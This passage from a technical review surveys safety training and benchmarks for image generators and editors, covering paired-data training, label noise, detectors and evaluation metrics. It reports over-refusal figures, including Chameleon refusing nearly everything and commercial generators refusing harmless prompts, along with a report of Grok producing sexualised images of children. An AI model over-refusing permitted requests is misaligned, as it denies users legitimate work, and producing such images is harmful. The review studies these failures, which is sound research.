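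| LlavaGuard | Picture | 16.93% | 15.00% | 10.47% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 37.67% | 30.86% | 31.42% |
| SafeEditor | Prompt and picture | 0.35% | 0.00% | 0.13% |

The way the comparison counts errors favours SafeEditor. The table counts an error whenever a filter blocks a safe picture, but counts one for SafeEditor only if it still hasn't accepted the picture after three rounds of editing. If SafeEditor needlessly changes a harmless picture and then accepts the result, the table counts that as correct. A fairer figure would be the share of safe pictures that SafeEditor edits at all, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

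The table also leaves out harm that systems miss, so a system that accepted everything would get the best possible score, 0%. The differences on SneakyPrompt are also small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 80 safe pictures, in which case GuardT2I's 1.23% would be a single mistake.

### Comparison with changing the prompt

The second test is more informative. Zhang and colleagues had SafeEditor edit pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 over several rounds and compared it with PromptGuard and with SAFREE, a training-free method that adjusts the prompt's internal representation. The harmful prompts came from I2P and SneakyPrompt:

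| Method | Safe pictures | Preference score | Intent score (1 to 3) | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.26% | 0.6825 | 1.790 | 33.57 | 0.5074 |
| PromptGuard | 96.92% | 0.7224 | 1.688 | 25.06 | 0.5194 |
| SAFREE | 93.84% | 0.6644 | 1.862 | 32.34 | 0.5031 |
| SafeEditor | 94.35% | 0.6957 | 1.878 | 32.55 | 0.5073 |

SafeEditor cut the share of unsafe pictures from 14.7% to 5.7%. PromptGuard cut it to 3.1% but weakened the match between picture and prompt much more than SafeEditor did. SAFREE performs nearly as well as SafeEditor on most measures and doesn't need a second model, so the case for SafeEditor depends on fairly small differences.

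Four of the five measures need careful interpretation. The preference score comes from a model trained to predict which pictures people like, rather than from people who viewed these pictures. For the intent score, GPT-4o rated how well each picture reinterpreted the unsafe request, with 1 for poor, 2 for fair and 3 for good. Pictures scored higher for abstraction and emotional benefit as well as for closeness to the request, and even SafeEditor's average was below 2.

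Zhang and colleagues use LPIPS to compare pictures generated from ordinary captions with the photographs those captions describe. The score is almost unchanged, which suggests that SafeEditor mostly leaves harmless pictures alone. They take this as proof that the edits are minimal, but it doesn't measure how much of a harmful picture survives repair. In one published example, SafeEditor's plan was to keep a tennis player and the court and to replace the blood with water or mud. Its description of the result was a woman crouching in an indoor sports setting among splashes of water.

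GPT-4o wrote the reasoning that SafeEditor learned to imitate, and it also judged which pictures were safe in the test. As with Kim and colleagues' use of ImageGuard, the test can't detect kinds of harm that the judging model misses.

SafeEditor also made images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Janus-Pro and Show-o safer, with little or no loss in CLIP score. These three generators work quite differently, so this is good evidence that one editor can be used with many generators.

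### Rounds, reasoning and input format

For the ablations, Zhang and colleagues measured safety with a separate classifier instead of GPT-4o. They compared the standard SafeEditor with variants trained on altered data:

| Change to the training data | Unsafe pictures | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first round, or the first two rounds, of each sequence | Fewer | Worse |
| No written reasoning | Fewer | Worse |
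| Original prompt and the same instruction in every round, with a reference to the content policies | Fewer | Better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, slightly worse on 1.4 |

The editor trained on all the rounds preserved the meaning of the request better, although every version trained for the same number of steps. The later rounds may help because they include pictures that GPT-4o rejected for not matching the prompt, such as the one with the gibberish sign.

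Written reasoning also helped the editor preserve what the prompt asked for. The standard model matched the prompt better than the version without reasoning more often than it did worse, by a margin of over 400 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and over 100 for version 1.4. The test sets contain about 11,300 prompts, so even the larger margin is only about 4% of them. The advantage grew as editing went on.

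The third change matters because the standard model receives the original prompt only in the first round, so in later rounds it can't compare its edits with what the user wanted. The mixed results don't show whether supplying the prompt every round helps, because the instruction changed as well.

All these variants produced fewer unsafe pictures than the standard model. Zhang and colleagues chose the standard model because it preserved more of what the user requested, but a developer with a stricter policy could reasonably choose one of the variants.

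Choosing how many rounds of editing to run when using the model involves a similar trade-off. Each extra round made SafeEditor's pictures safer and raised their predicted aesthetic score. After three rounds, however, some pictures showed what Zhang and colleagues call "over-caution", and their overall quality fell. Jeon and colleagues found the same trade-off when rewriting prompts. With their 3-billion-parameter model, going from one round to three cut the share of unsafe images from 18% to 13%, but also lowered a score for matching the original prompt from 0.233 to 0.212.

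### Confining the edit

Repair can be limited to the unsafe parts of a picture. *REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining existing models without training any of them. A vision-language model finds each forbidden element, draws a box around it and suggests a replacement. An editing method called LOCATEdit then identifies which part of the picture to change, and the system cancels any change outside the box.

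The box matters most when an image contains several people or objects. Without it, an instruction to clothe a nude woman also altered the clothed man beside her. In images with several subjects, the box reduced the LPIPS distance between the original and edited backgrounds from 0.166 to 0.058. Some of this reduction is automatic, because the measurement covers only the area outside the box, where the system blocks edits.

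Singh and colleagues also showed 18 original and 18 edited pictures to 35 students. The students recognised forbidden content in about 96% of judgements of the originals and 15% of judgements of the edited pictures. Nobody has compared this system directly with SafeEditor. Like the mask in VisualErase, a box helps less when the harmful content fills much of the picture.

### Running time, errors and removal

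Repair doesn't change the generator's weights, so it avoids the loss of quality that retraining a generator can cause. But it adds time to every picture. A harmless picture needs one inspection, and a harmful one that takes three edits needs up to four. Zhang and colleagues report no running times. In the system that Singh and colleagues tested, inspection took 1.6 seconds per picture with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a local H100 and 7.2 seconds with Gemini 3.5 Flash over the internet, and each edit took another one to two seconds. Qwen-Image-Edit, a larger editor, averaged 17.1 seconds per edit on two A100 processors in tests by Yang and colleagues. PromptGuard, by contrast, adds almost no time.

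SafeEditor also determines when to stop editing, so a harmful picture that it fails to detect goes straight to the user. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model inside Nexus-Gen, detected the forbidden category in 83% of 800 test pictures, but in only 60% of those with public figures. Some of the pictures it missed may not have contained the forbidden element, because Singh and colleagues took the labels from the prompts without checking the pictures. GPT-4o, a larger model, declined to answer for 41 of the pictures, 40 of which showed public figures.

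A second model with different weaknesses could check the final picture, and the application could withhold anything that still fails. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs this kind of check after rewriting a prompt. If the picture fails, the system redraws it in a safer style.

SafeEditor's policy is harder to change than an untrained system's. SafeEditor learned its rules from its training data, and they prohibit nudity even in art and don't cover politics. New rules would probably require new examples and more training, whereas Singh and colleagues only have to edit the instructions to their vision-language model.

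Like an output filter, SafeEditor protects only generators that the developer runs. Yang and colleagues found that such protection disappeared when they ran the open model behind Qwen's image editor on their own machines. The hosted version blocked 62% of requests involving unsafe sexual images, but the open model carried out every request in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining SafeEditor with a generator that has had safety training, but they did not test that combination.

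## How the quality, number and mix of pairs change the result

Sets of pairs can be better or worse in four fairly independent ways. The first is whether the labels are right. A picture labeled as a fight outside a bakery may show no fight, or the one labeled safe may still show one. Sets also differ in how closely the two pictures in each pair match, how many kinds of harm they cover, and how many harmless requests they include that the model should carry out as before. Developers usually improve several of these at once, so it is rarely clear which one led to a better result.

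A few experiments come close to changing only one property of the training pairs. The image experiments all used text-to-image generators, mostly to remove nudity, and none trained an instruction-based editor for safety.

### Wrong labels

Kim and colleagues deliberately replaced some of PAIR's 1,000 filtered nudity training pairs with three kinds of bad pairs: the nude picture in both places, the clothed picture in both places, or the two pictures swapped. Real pipelines can produce all three. The nude picture appears twice when the editor fails to change it, and a pair has two clothed pictures if the generator draws a clothed person when asked for a nude one. A swap requires mixed-up files or a classifier that misjudges both pictures.

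PAIR's target is the safe prediction minus η times the difference between the harmful and safe predictions. Suppose a prediction is a single number, 1 for a nude person and 0 for a clothed one, and η is 1. Leaving the captions aside, the targets are:

| Pair | Picture in the harmful place | Picture in the safe place | Target for nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nude | Clothed | −1 |
| Clothed picture twice | Clothed | Clothed | 0 |
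| Nude picture twice | Nude | Nude | 1 |
| Swapped | Clothed | Nude | 2 |

On this simple account, two clothed pictures still teach something useful, only more weakly. Two nude pictures teach the generator to change nothing, and a swapped pair pushes it towards more nudity. Kim and colleagues mixed the three kinds and did not test them separately. These are the results:

| Bad pairs out of 1,000 | Attack success rate (ASR) | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
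|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67% | 16.93 | 25.10 | 0.751 |
| 250 | 3.33% | 16.96 | 25.10 | 0.751 |
| 500 | 4.67% | 17.11 | 25.09 | 0.752 |
| 1,000 | 11.33% | 17.05 | 25.12 | 0.781 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 pictures. If so, the four models drew nudity in 8, 10, 14 and 34 of them. On those counts, the first 250 bad pairs added two pictures with nudity, and the last 500 added 20. An error rate of 8%, which is realistic after automatic filtering, would probably make no visible difference in this test.

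Even the model trained entirely on bad pairs did far better than the original generator, whose ASR was 51%. Kim and colleagues attribute PAIR's tolerance of bad pairs to the captions, which guide the training alongside the pictures. Presumably the captions stayed correct when the pictures changed. In another of their experiments, training with captions and no picture guidance gave an ASR of 4.67%, the same as training with half the pairs corrupted and better than training with all of them corrupted.

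Preference training may tolerate errors less well, because a swapped pair directly rewards the harmful picture. For language models, *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO got markedly worse as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. For image generators, *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) found that an adapted DPO loss still worked reasonably well with 30% of labels flipped, but those labels recorded general preferences rather than safety. *DeDPO* (2026) adds a correction for noisy machine-made labels to DPO for image generators. No published study appears to have flipped safety labels in a method like AlignGuard.

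AlignGuard seems to tolerate harmful prompts that produce harmless pictures, since it worked even though classifiers flagged only 43% of the pictures from CoProV2's harmful prompts. ShieldCLIP, which covers several kinds of harm, gives clearer evidence that labels matter. Going back to labelling every generated item as harmful nearly doubled its unsafe share.

A label can also be wrong because it records only which of two outputs is better, not whether either is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to check 92,840 preference pairs from two well-known text datasets and kept only the 11.8% with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. In one dataset, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, and in the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. The same could happen with pictures if a labeller prefers a fight with a little blood to a fight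 with a lot, so each picture needs its own label as safe or unsafe.

### Why the worst data gave the best SSIM

The model trained entirely on bad pairs has the highest SSIM in Kim and colleagues' table because it removed less nudity and so changed the pictures less. SSIM here measures how similar a picture is to the original generator's version, so a high score doesn't show that a safety-trained model preserves pictures well. Putting clothes on a person lowers the score, while a generator that kept drawing the same nude would score a perfect 1.

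FID and the CLIP score, the other two measures of fidelity, could not have revealed the problem either, because they were measured using ordinary photo captions, which give the generator little or no nudity to remove. A developer who looked only at FID, the CLIP score and SSIM would have concluded that the corrupted data was harmless or even slightly beneficial.

Kim and colleagues apply the same reasoning to SPM, calling its high SSIM uninformative because SPM left so much nudity. They compare SSIM only among methods with an ASR below 10%. That rule excludes the fully corrupted model, and the other three have almost identical scores. The 10% limit is arbitrary, but some limit is necessary. Measuring preservation only on pictures that no longer contain the harm would be better still.

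### How many pairs

Kim and colleagues also trained PAIR on sets of different sizes:

| Clean pairs | ASR | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.67% | 17.09 | 0.758 |
| 500 | 3.33% | 17.20 | 0.749 |
| 1,000 | 2.67% | 16.93 | 0.751 |
| 10,000 | 2.33% | 17.19 | 0.751 |

A hundred pairs were enough to beat ESD, which had an ASR of 8%, and increasing the number from 1,000 to 10,000 removed nudity from perhaps one more test picture. Kim and colleagues conclude that the contrast within each pair matters more than the amount of data. However, they used the same training recipe for every set, with 1,000 steps and one pair per step, so most of the 10,000 pairs were never used in fine-tuning, although all of them helped to choose the starting weights. Longer training might have made more use of them.

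An earlier study, *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024), found an even lower number. It introduced DUO, which applies DPO to pairs made with SDEdit. The study varied the number of nudity pairs from 1 to 1,024 and tested the resulting models with adversarial prompts. Safety improved up to about 64 pairs and then levelled off. SafeGen, which replaces nudity with a mosaic, needed only 100 sets of pictures.

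These numbers are low partly because the task is narrow. DUO used the prompt "naked" for its harmful pictures and "dressed" for its safe ones. After the first hundred pictures, a thousand more from the same prompt add little that is new.

The results for a broader set are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard on parts of CoProV2:

| Share of the data | Approximate pairs | Unsafe share | FID | CLIP score |
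|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,570 | 10% | 72.87 | 27.30 |
| 25% | 3,920 | 16% | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 7,850 | 17% | 72.76 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 15,690 | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The paper describes this as the expected decline in performance with less data, but the smallest set gave safer results than sets two and a half and five times its size. The CLIP score is also odd, as it hardly changes between 10% and 50% of the data, then rises by five points with the full set. Some other difference between the full run and the smaller ones might explain these results better than the number of pairs. The table supports using all the data, but it doesn't show how much a developer would lose by using less.

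### A few clean pairs or many noisy ones

Developers often say that a few clean examples are better than many noisy ones. PAIR's two experiments allow a rough test of this for nudity:

| Clean pairs | Bad pairs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.67% |
| 750 | 250 | 3.33% |
| 500 | 0 | 3.33% |
| 500 | 500 | 4.67% |
| 100 | 0 | 6.67% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 11.33% |

Adding 500 bad pairs to 500 clean ones raised the ASR from 3.33% to 4.67%, but the mixed set still beat 100 clean pairs. Filtering out bad pairs therefore helps, unless the filter is so strict that it leaves only 100 good ones. A set of 750 clean and 250 bad pairs performed as well as 500 clean ones, so the bad pairs did about as much harm as losing a third of the clean ones.

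The claim therefore holds for nudity, but only within limits. The gap between 3.33% and 4.67% is only about four test pictures, though it is probably real because repeated runs on the clean set varied by only 0.2 points. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for violence, hate or any other harm.

Random corruption is also less harmful than the errors of a real pipeline. If an editor always fails on people lying down, the bad pairs all concern people lying down, and few clean pairs remain to train the generator on that case. Even with an overall error rate of only 5%, the generator could learn nothing useful about such pictures.

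### Closeness of the match

Many developers argue that closely matching the two images in a pair isolates the harm, but they rarely test this. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) says that "surgical removal" of harmful content ensures the model suppresses only the unsafe features, and supports this with sample pictures. Park and colleagues show that changing a word in the prompt can change the whole scene, while SDEdit keeps most of it. They did not train a generator on each kind of pair to see whether the difference mattered.

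In the most direct test, changing how the pairs were made had almost no effect. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used existing generators trained to make a picture in two to eight steps instead of fifty or more. They made nudity pairs with SDEdit and varied the amount of noise. The amount of nudity after training and the change in harmless pictures varied little across noise levels.

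PAIR's results point partly the other way. When Kim and colleagues swapped one instruction-based editor for another, the ASR hardly changed, but a deliberately weaker editing method did about as much damage as corrupting half the pairs. The weaker method may have matched the scenes less closely, or it may have left nudity in some of the safe pictures, which would be a labelling error. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because Kim and colleagues did not check the edited pictures with a classifier. For DUO, Park and colleagues checked their pairs with NudeNet and regenerated any pair in which it found nudity in the safe picture or none in the harmful one.

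Large differences in how closely the two pictures in a pair match affect the result. With AlignGuard, three times as many pictures remained unsafe when the preferred picture was plain black as when it was a safe counterpart of the unsafe one. Beyond some point, a closer match may bring little gain, at least on the usual measures. Settling this would require verifying that every safe picture is safe, then varying only how closely it matches the unsafe one.

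Some targets may have no matched counterpart. Patel and colleagues point out that no object is the natural replacement for a golf ball or a church. For objects, they dropped the preferred picture from the loss and used separate pictures of other objects to preserve the generator's abilities. Across ten objects, a classifier's recognition rate for the unwanted object fell from 64% to 0%, while its rate for the others fell from 62.2% to 60.9%. Unmatched harmless examples were enough to protect the other objects. The test did not measure whether a request for a golf ball on a lawn still produced the lawn.

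### Coverage of harms

Violence is harder to cover than nudity. Park and colleagues could not remove it well with a single LoRA, so they split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, made 64 pairs for each, and merged the four LoRAs. Training was still less stable than for nudity, and the finished generator blocked fewer attacks. They suggest that violence is more abstract and complex. The pairs were also less precise. For example, the safe counterpart of "a man, with a gun" was "a man, with peace", which names nothing he might hold instead.

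In AlignGuard, pairs for one kind of harm also protected against others. Each of its seven experts, trained on pairs for a single category, cut the average share of unsafe images across all categories from 51% to between 14% and 23%. With the self-harm expert, 25% of self-harm prompts still produced unsafe images, compared with 16% with the hate expert. Poor results in a category therefore don't necessarily mean that it needs more pairs, and adding pairs for a category may not help that category most.

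AlignGuard also did well on 200 concepts missing from its training data, but an outside test was less encouraging. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 36.5% for AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 12.2% for the newer method it proposes. Liu and colleagues had measured unsafe shares between 12% and 17% on the same generator. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the newer test averaged over several categories of attack, while Liu and colleagues used ordinary unsafe prompts for this generator. They do suggest that training on many unsafe concepts may not prepare a model for the many ways of asking for them.

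No experiment has held the number of pairs constant and varied only the number of harms, so the benefit of covering many harms is still an assumption, though a reasonable one.

### The share of harmless examples

Most studies of harmless training examples test whether including them helps, not how many to include.

Patel and colleagues trained generators not to draw a particular film star, using the same set of pairs with several losses. On one generator, plain DPO removed the star completely but reduced a detector's recognition of other celebrities from 68.0% to 8.6%. AlignGuard's loss, which adds the harmless prompt, also removed the star and kept recognition of the others at 32.8%. Patel and colleagues' own loss, which has a separate term for harmless prompts, kept it at 55.1%. On a second generator, AlignGuard's loss again protected the other celebrities better than plain DPO, but it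 left the star recognisable in 34.4% of pictures, compared with 25.0% for plain DPO.

When Patel and colleagues put more weight on harmless examples, the generator preserved more harmless content but removed less harmful content. The best weight was 100 for faces and 10 for nudity, so a setting that works for one harm may not suit another.

Sometimes the trade-off is very mild. *TILDE* (2026) found that adding harmless prompts while erasing the cartoon character Pikachu better preserved related subjects and did not measurably weaken the erasure. Its loss penalises a picture only if the unwanted concept is present above a set level, so harmless pictures do not interfere with the erasure.

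The choice of harmless examples may matter more than their number. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), training protected 40 everyday concepts, and pictures of another 40 outside the training set stayed almost as good as before. Everyday subjects seem easy to protect with a small sample, but subjects close to the harm are harder. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) therefore builds its harmless prompts from concepts that often appear with the unwanted one. For the bakery fight, these might include crowds, raised arms and boxing gloves. Park and colleagues tested whether a generator trained to avoid violence could still draw ketchup and strawberry jam, which look like blood.

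Better examples may not completely remove the conflict between erasing one concept and preserving its neighbours. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that when two concepts overlap inside a generator, strongly erasing one must damage the other. When STEREO erased "dog" completely, its score for preserving neighbouring concepts fell to 1.8 out of 100. ESD scored 93.5 but erased only 75% of the dogs. Neither method trained on matched pairs, so pairs might still do better.

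### Where to spend the effort

Checking whether each picture is harmful has the strongest support, from both PAIR and ShieldCLIP. The arithmetic of PAIR's target suggests checking the safe pictures first, because a supposedly safe picture that still contains the harm does more damage than a supposedly harmful picture that is harmless. This order is an inference, since no experiment has tested the kinds of error separately. Once the pairs are moderately accurate, PAIR's results give little reason to remove the last few bad ones, unless they cluster in one kind of scene.

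For a narrow visual harm such as nudity, a few hundred clean pairs are a sensible start, and 1,000 may be enough. Applying these numbers to other narrow harms is an inference. For violence or hate, a developer could begin with a few hundred pairs for each distinct kind of scene, train, and then double the set to see whether the results improve. If they don't, adding new scenes and wordings will probably help more than adding pictures of the same kind.

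The choice of loss is worth checking before collecting more data, because it can change the result even when the pairs stay the same. Patel and colleagues trained the fast generator SD-Turbo on identical nudity pairs with five preference losses. The original generator's pictures contained 876 exposed body parts, while the trained versions' pictures contained between 6 and 143, depending on the loss. When the model answers with a refusal, improving the text may also take less effort than adding pairs, since replacing VisTA's specific reasons with generic refusals sharply reduced its refusal rate.

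The training set should include harmless requests from the beginning, and there is good evidence for including them. Most should probably resemble the harmful requests, such as a request for a cook with a knife, though this is inferred from the damage that several methods do to related concepts. The right proportion is unknown, so developers have to find it through trial runs that measure both safety and how well harmless content is preserved.

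A good editor is worth using to make the pairs, but the evidence does not justify discarding many correct pairs to raise the average similarity score. This advice may not apply when training instruction-based editors, because their users can see every needless change to their own picture. An experiment that deliberately corrupts an editor's training pairs could test this, with separate runs for each kind of bad pair, including wrong labels and loose matches. Training an editor would take longer than training Stable Diffusion with PAIR, which takes less than half an hour, but the experiment should still be practical.

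## Testing for harm, over-refusal and lost content

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. In Uni-SafeBench, the benchmark of Peng and colleagues, the unified model Chameleon came close to this. It had the highest overall safety rate of 16 models, 99.3%, but answered only 24.5% of the questions correctly in a standard test of understanding pictures. Developers therefore need to test three kinds of request and report the results together:

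| Kind of request | Example for a picture of two men talking outside a bakery | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Make one man punch the other" | Refusal, safe picture, harmful picture or failed edit |
| Harmless but similar | "Make the men bump fists" | Carried out, refused, or replaced with something tamer |
| Ordinary | "Make it snow" | Carried out or not, and what else changed |

Failed edits need their own label because a model that follows instructions badly will otherwise look safe.

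Tests of an image editor should vary the source image as well as the instruction, trying each instruction on several pictures and each picture with several instructions. The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* reports that users had xAI's chatbot replace the clothes of people in photographs with bikinis or lingerie, and that the chatbot produced sexualised images of children. A test that varied only the instruction would not show whether an editor treats a photograph of a child differently from one of an adult.

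### EditSafetyBench

EditSafetyBench, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps the wording constant and varies the image. It contains 330 safe and 330 unsafe images from an existing collection, spread evenly over 11 categories of harm. Half are AI-generated. To avoid borderline cases, Yang and colleagues scored the collection with OpenAI's moderation tool, then took the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe images with the highest.

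Every image comes with the same nine instructions (three neutral, three risk-reducing and three harmful), making 5,940 requests in total. The instructions mention nothing specific to any image, so any difference in how a system treats safe and unsafe images must come from the images themselves.

Yang and colleagues put all the requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, and Alibaba's Qwen editor in its hosted and open versions. They counted a request as blocked if the system refused it or kept returning an error. The open version of Qwen blocked nothing. These are the rates for the others:

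| Image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Gemini and GPT react much more to the text than to the image. A harmful instruction raises their block rates by more than 55 percentage points, while an unsafe image with a neutral instruction raises them by about 15. The moderation tool, by contrast, gave a higher average score to unsafe images with neutral instructions (0.195) than to safe images with harmful instructions (0.113).

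The systems also show little sign of evaluating the image and the instruction together. Gemini and GPT blocked requests to hide sensitive content in unsafe images almost as often as requests to improve those images.

In Yang and colleagues' results, the hosted Qwen editor's block rate hardly depends on the instruction and rises about sixfold or more when the image is unsafe. This indicates that the editor responds mainly to the image, although they suggest that it applies the text filtering described above, only less strictly. About half of its blocks on unsafe images came from the sexual category.

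Sexual content is an exception for the other systems too. GPT carried out 60.4% of requests on safe images in this category and 14.8% on unsafe ones. For hate, the figures were 65.9% and 68.1%, so the content of the picture made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues attribute the exception for sexual content to the long history of nudity classifiers. An average over all categories would hide the difference between them, so developers should report each category separately.

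Over-refusals in the benchmark are refusals of neutral or risk-reducing edits to safe images, or of risk-reducing edits to unsafe ones. The over-refusal rate was 14.0% for Gemini, 11.5% for GPT and 4.7% for hosted Qwen. When Yang and colleagues tried the same instructions on 200 everyday photographs from MagicBrush, an editing dataset, the rates fell to 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT. The everyday set has no unsafe images, so the fairer comparison is with the benchmark's safe images alone, where the rates were 10.9% and 7.0%. Gemini therefore refused harmless edits three times as often when the picture had a sensitive theme, and GPT ten times as often, a difference that a single over-refusal rate for all harmless requests would conceal.

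EditSafetyBench records whether a system returned a picture but not what the picture showed. An editor trained to answer harmful requests with safe pictures would therefore appear to have no protection. The benchmark's requests are worded generally, so it also leaves out those that are harmful only when combined with a particular picture. All the systems tested date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently. The test is cheap to repeat, as it cost between $65 and $232 for each commercial system.

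### Judging the finished picture

UniSAFE, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, judges the output itself. It starts from 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turns them into several kinds of request: a written prompt, an edit of one picture, a combination of two pictures, and a four-turn conversation that begins with a prompt and continues with three edits. Because the intended result stays the same, the attack success rates show how the form of the request affects safety:

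| Model | Written prompt | One edit | Two pictures combined | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

Both commercial models were less safe as editors than as generators, and Gemini was least safe over four turns. Developers who test only single prompts would underestimate the risk. Lee and colleagues also found that models were less likely to produce sexual and disturbing content than violent, dangerous or illicit content.

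The open models show the reverse pattern, but this doesn't make them safe editors. OmniGen2 produced harmful pictures in only 17.4% of the four-turn conversations, but it has no mechanism for refusing, so it probably failed to follow the instructions across turns. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their risk scores cannot distinguish safety from a failure to follow instructions. Running harmless four-turn edits alongside the harmful ones would distinguish the two. If a model completes only a fifth of the harmless conversations, a low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety.

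Uni-SafeBench includes 229 malicious edits. BAGEL refused none of them, and 45.0% of its responses were safe. A vision-language model judged each picture twice, once with a summary of the request and once without. The judge classified 50.2% of BAGEL's edits as unsafe when it had the summary, but only 27.1% when it did not. A small change, such as making a person look slightly injured, is hard to recognise as harmful without knowing what the user wanted. Human experts agreed with the judge on 93.0% of edits when it had the summary and 79.9% when it did not, so a judge of edited pictures should always receive the request.

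The choice of judge also affects the measured rate of harm. When Peng and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter judge with a much larger one, the share of edits rated unsafe rose from 36.0% to 42.3% for the same pictures.

Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmless requests.

### Over-refusal by text-to-image generators

*OVERT* tests this for generators with 4,600 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, in nine categories. A typical example asks for an illustrated tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the game Minecraft. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash converted most of the prompts from an existing set of text requests. For a smaller set of 1,800, it also wrote harmful versions, of which 1,785 remained after checking. The table shows the average refusal rates on both:

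| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused or answered with a safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an output filter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Across systems and categories, greater safety tended to come with more refusals of harmless prompts (rank correlation 0.898). But the trade-off is not fixed, since the developer version of DALL-E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro.

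Matching harmful prompts with harmless ones showed that some systems refused the harmless ones more often, a fault that separate tests could have missed. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74.0% and 67.0% respectively. These systems were evidently reacting to something other than the harm.

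These rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the dataset kept only prompts that Chameleon refused often enough in eight attempts. The generators are also old, and most of their refusals came from filters around the model. A developer testing a fine-tuned generator would also need to check whether the picture still contains what the harmless prompt requested. For example, a peaceful village in response to the Minecraft prompt wouldn't count as a refusal, but it would leave out what the user asked for.

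### Nudity detectors

NudeNet, the detector that most studies of concept erasure use, makes many mistakes on generated images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested it on selected images in which the nudity was easy to see and found it right 68% to 73% of the time. It missed nudity and also reported nudity that was not there.

False alarms from nudity detectors can dominate the results. In *TEA* (2026), a paper on an erasure method, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures that FLUX.1-dev made from one set of adversarial prompts, while LlavaGuard rated 11.5% of the same pictures unsafe. After erasure, the figures were 12.2% and 0.3%. Some of the pictures still flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. In *VisualErase*, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 pictures, but a stricter check for recognisable anatomy flagged none. The stricter check missed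 4 of 19 explicit pictures in a trial, so it may undercount them.

Studies also use different NudeNet settings. NudeNet gives each detection a confidence score, and researchers choose the minimum score that counts. Kim and colleagues used 0.7 and counted four kinds of exposed body part. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) used 0.6 and also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raised the minimum to 0.8 to reduce false alarms. Nudity rates from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the settings match.

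A developer who has labelled a sample by hand can correct for the detector's errors:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a model's pictures as nude. If it catches 90% of nude pictures and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true share of nude pictures is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 2.5%. Most of the flagged pictures would not be nude. The error rates have to be measured on pictures from the same model, because a detector that works well on photographs may not work well on watercolours.

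### Measures of lost content

FID compares two whole sets of pictures. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) gives the formula:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The formula does not compare each edited picture with its source, so an editor's FID would be the same if it sent every user somebody else's edited photograph. The features are also insensitive to texture and sharpness because they come from a network trained to recognise objects.

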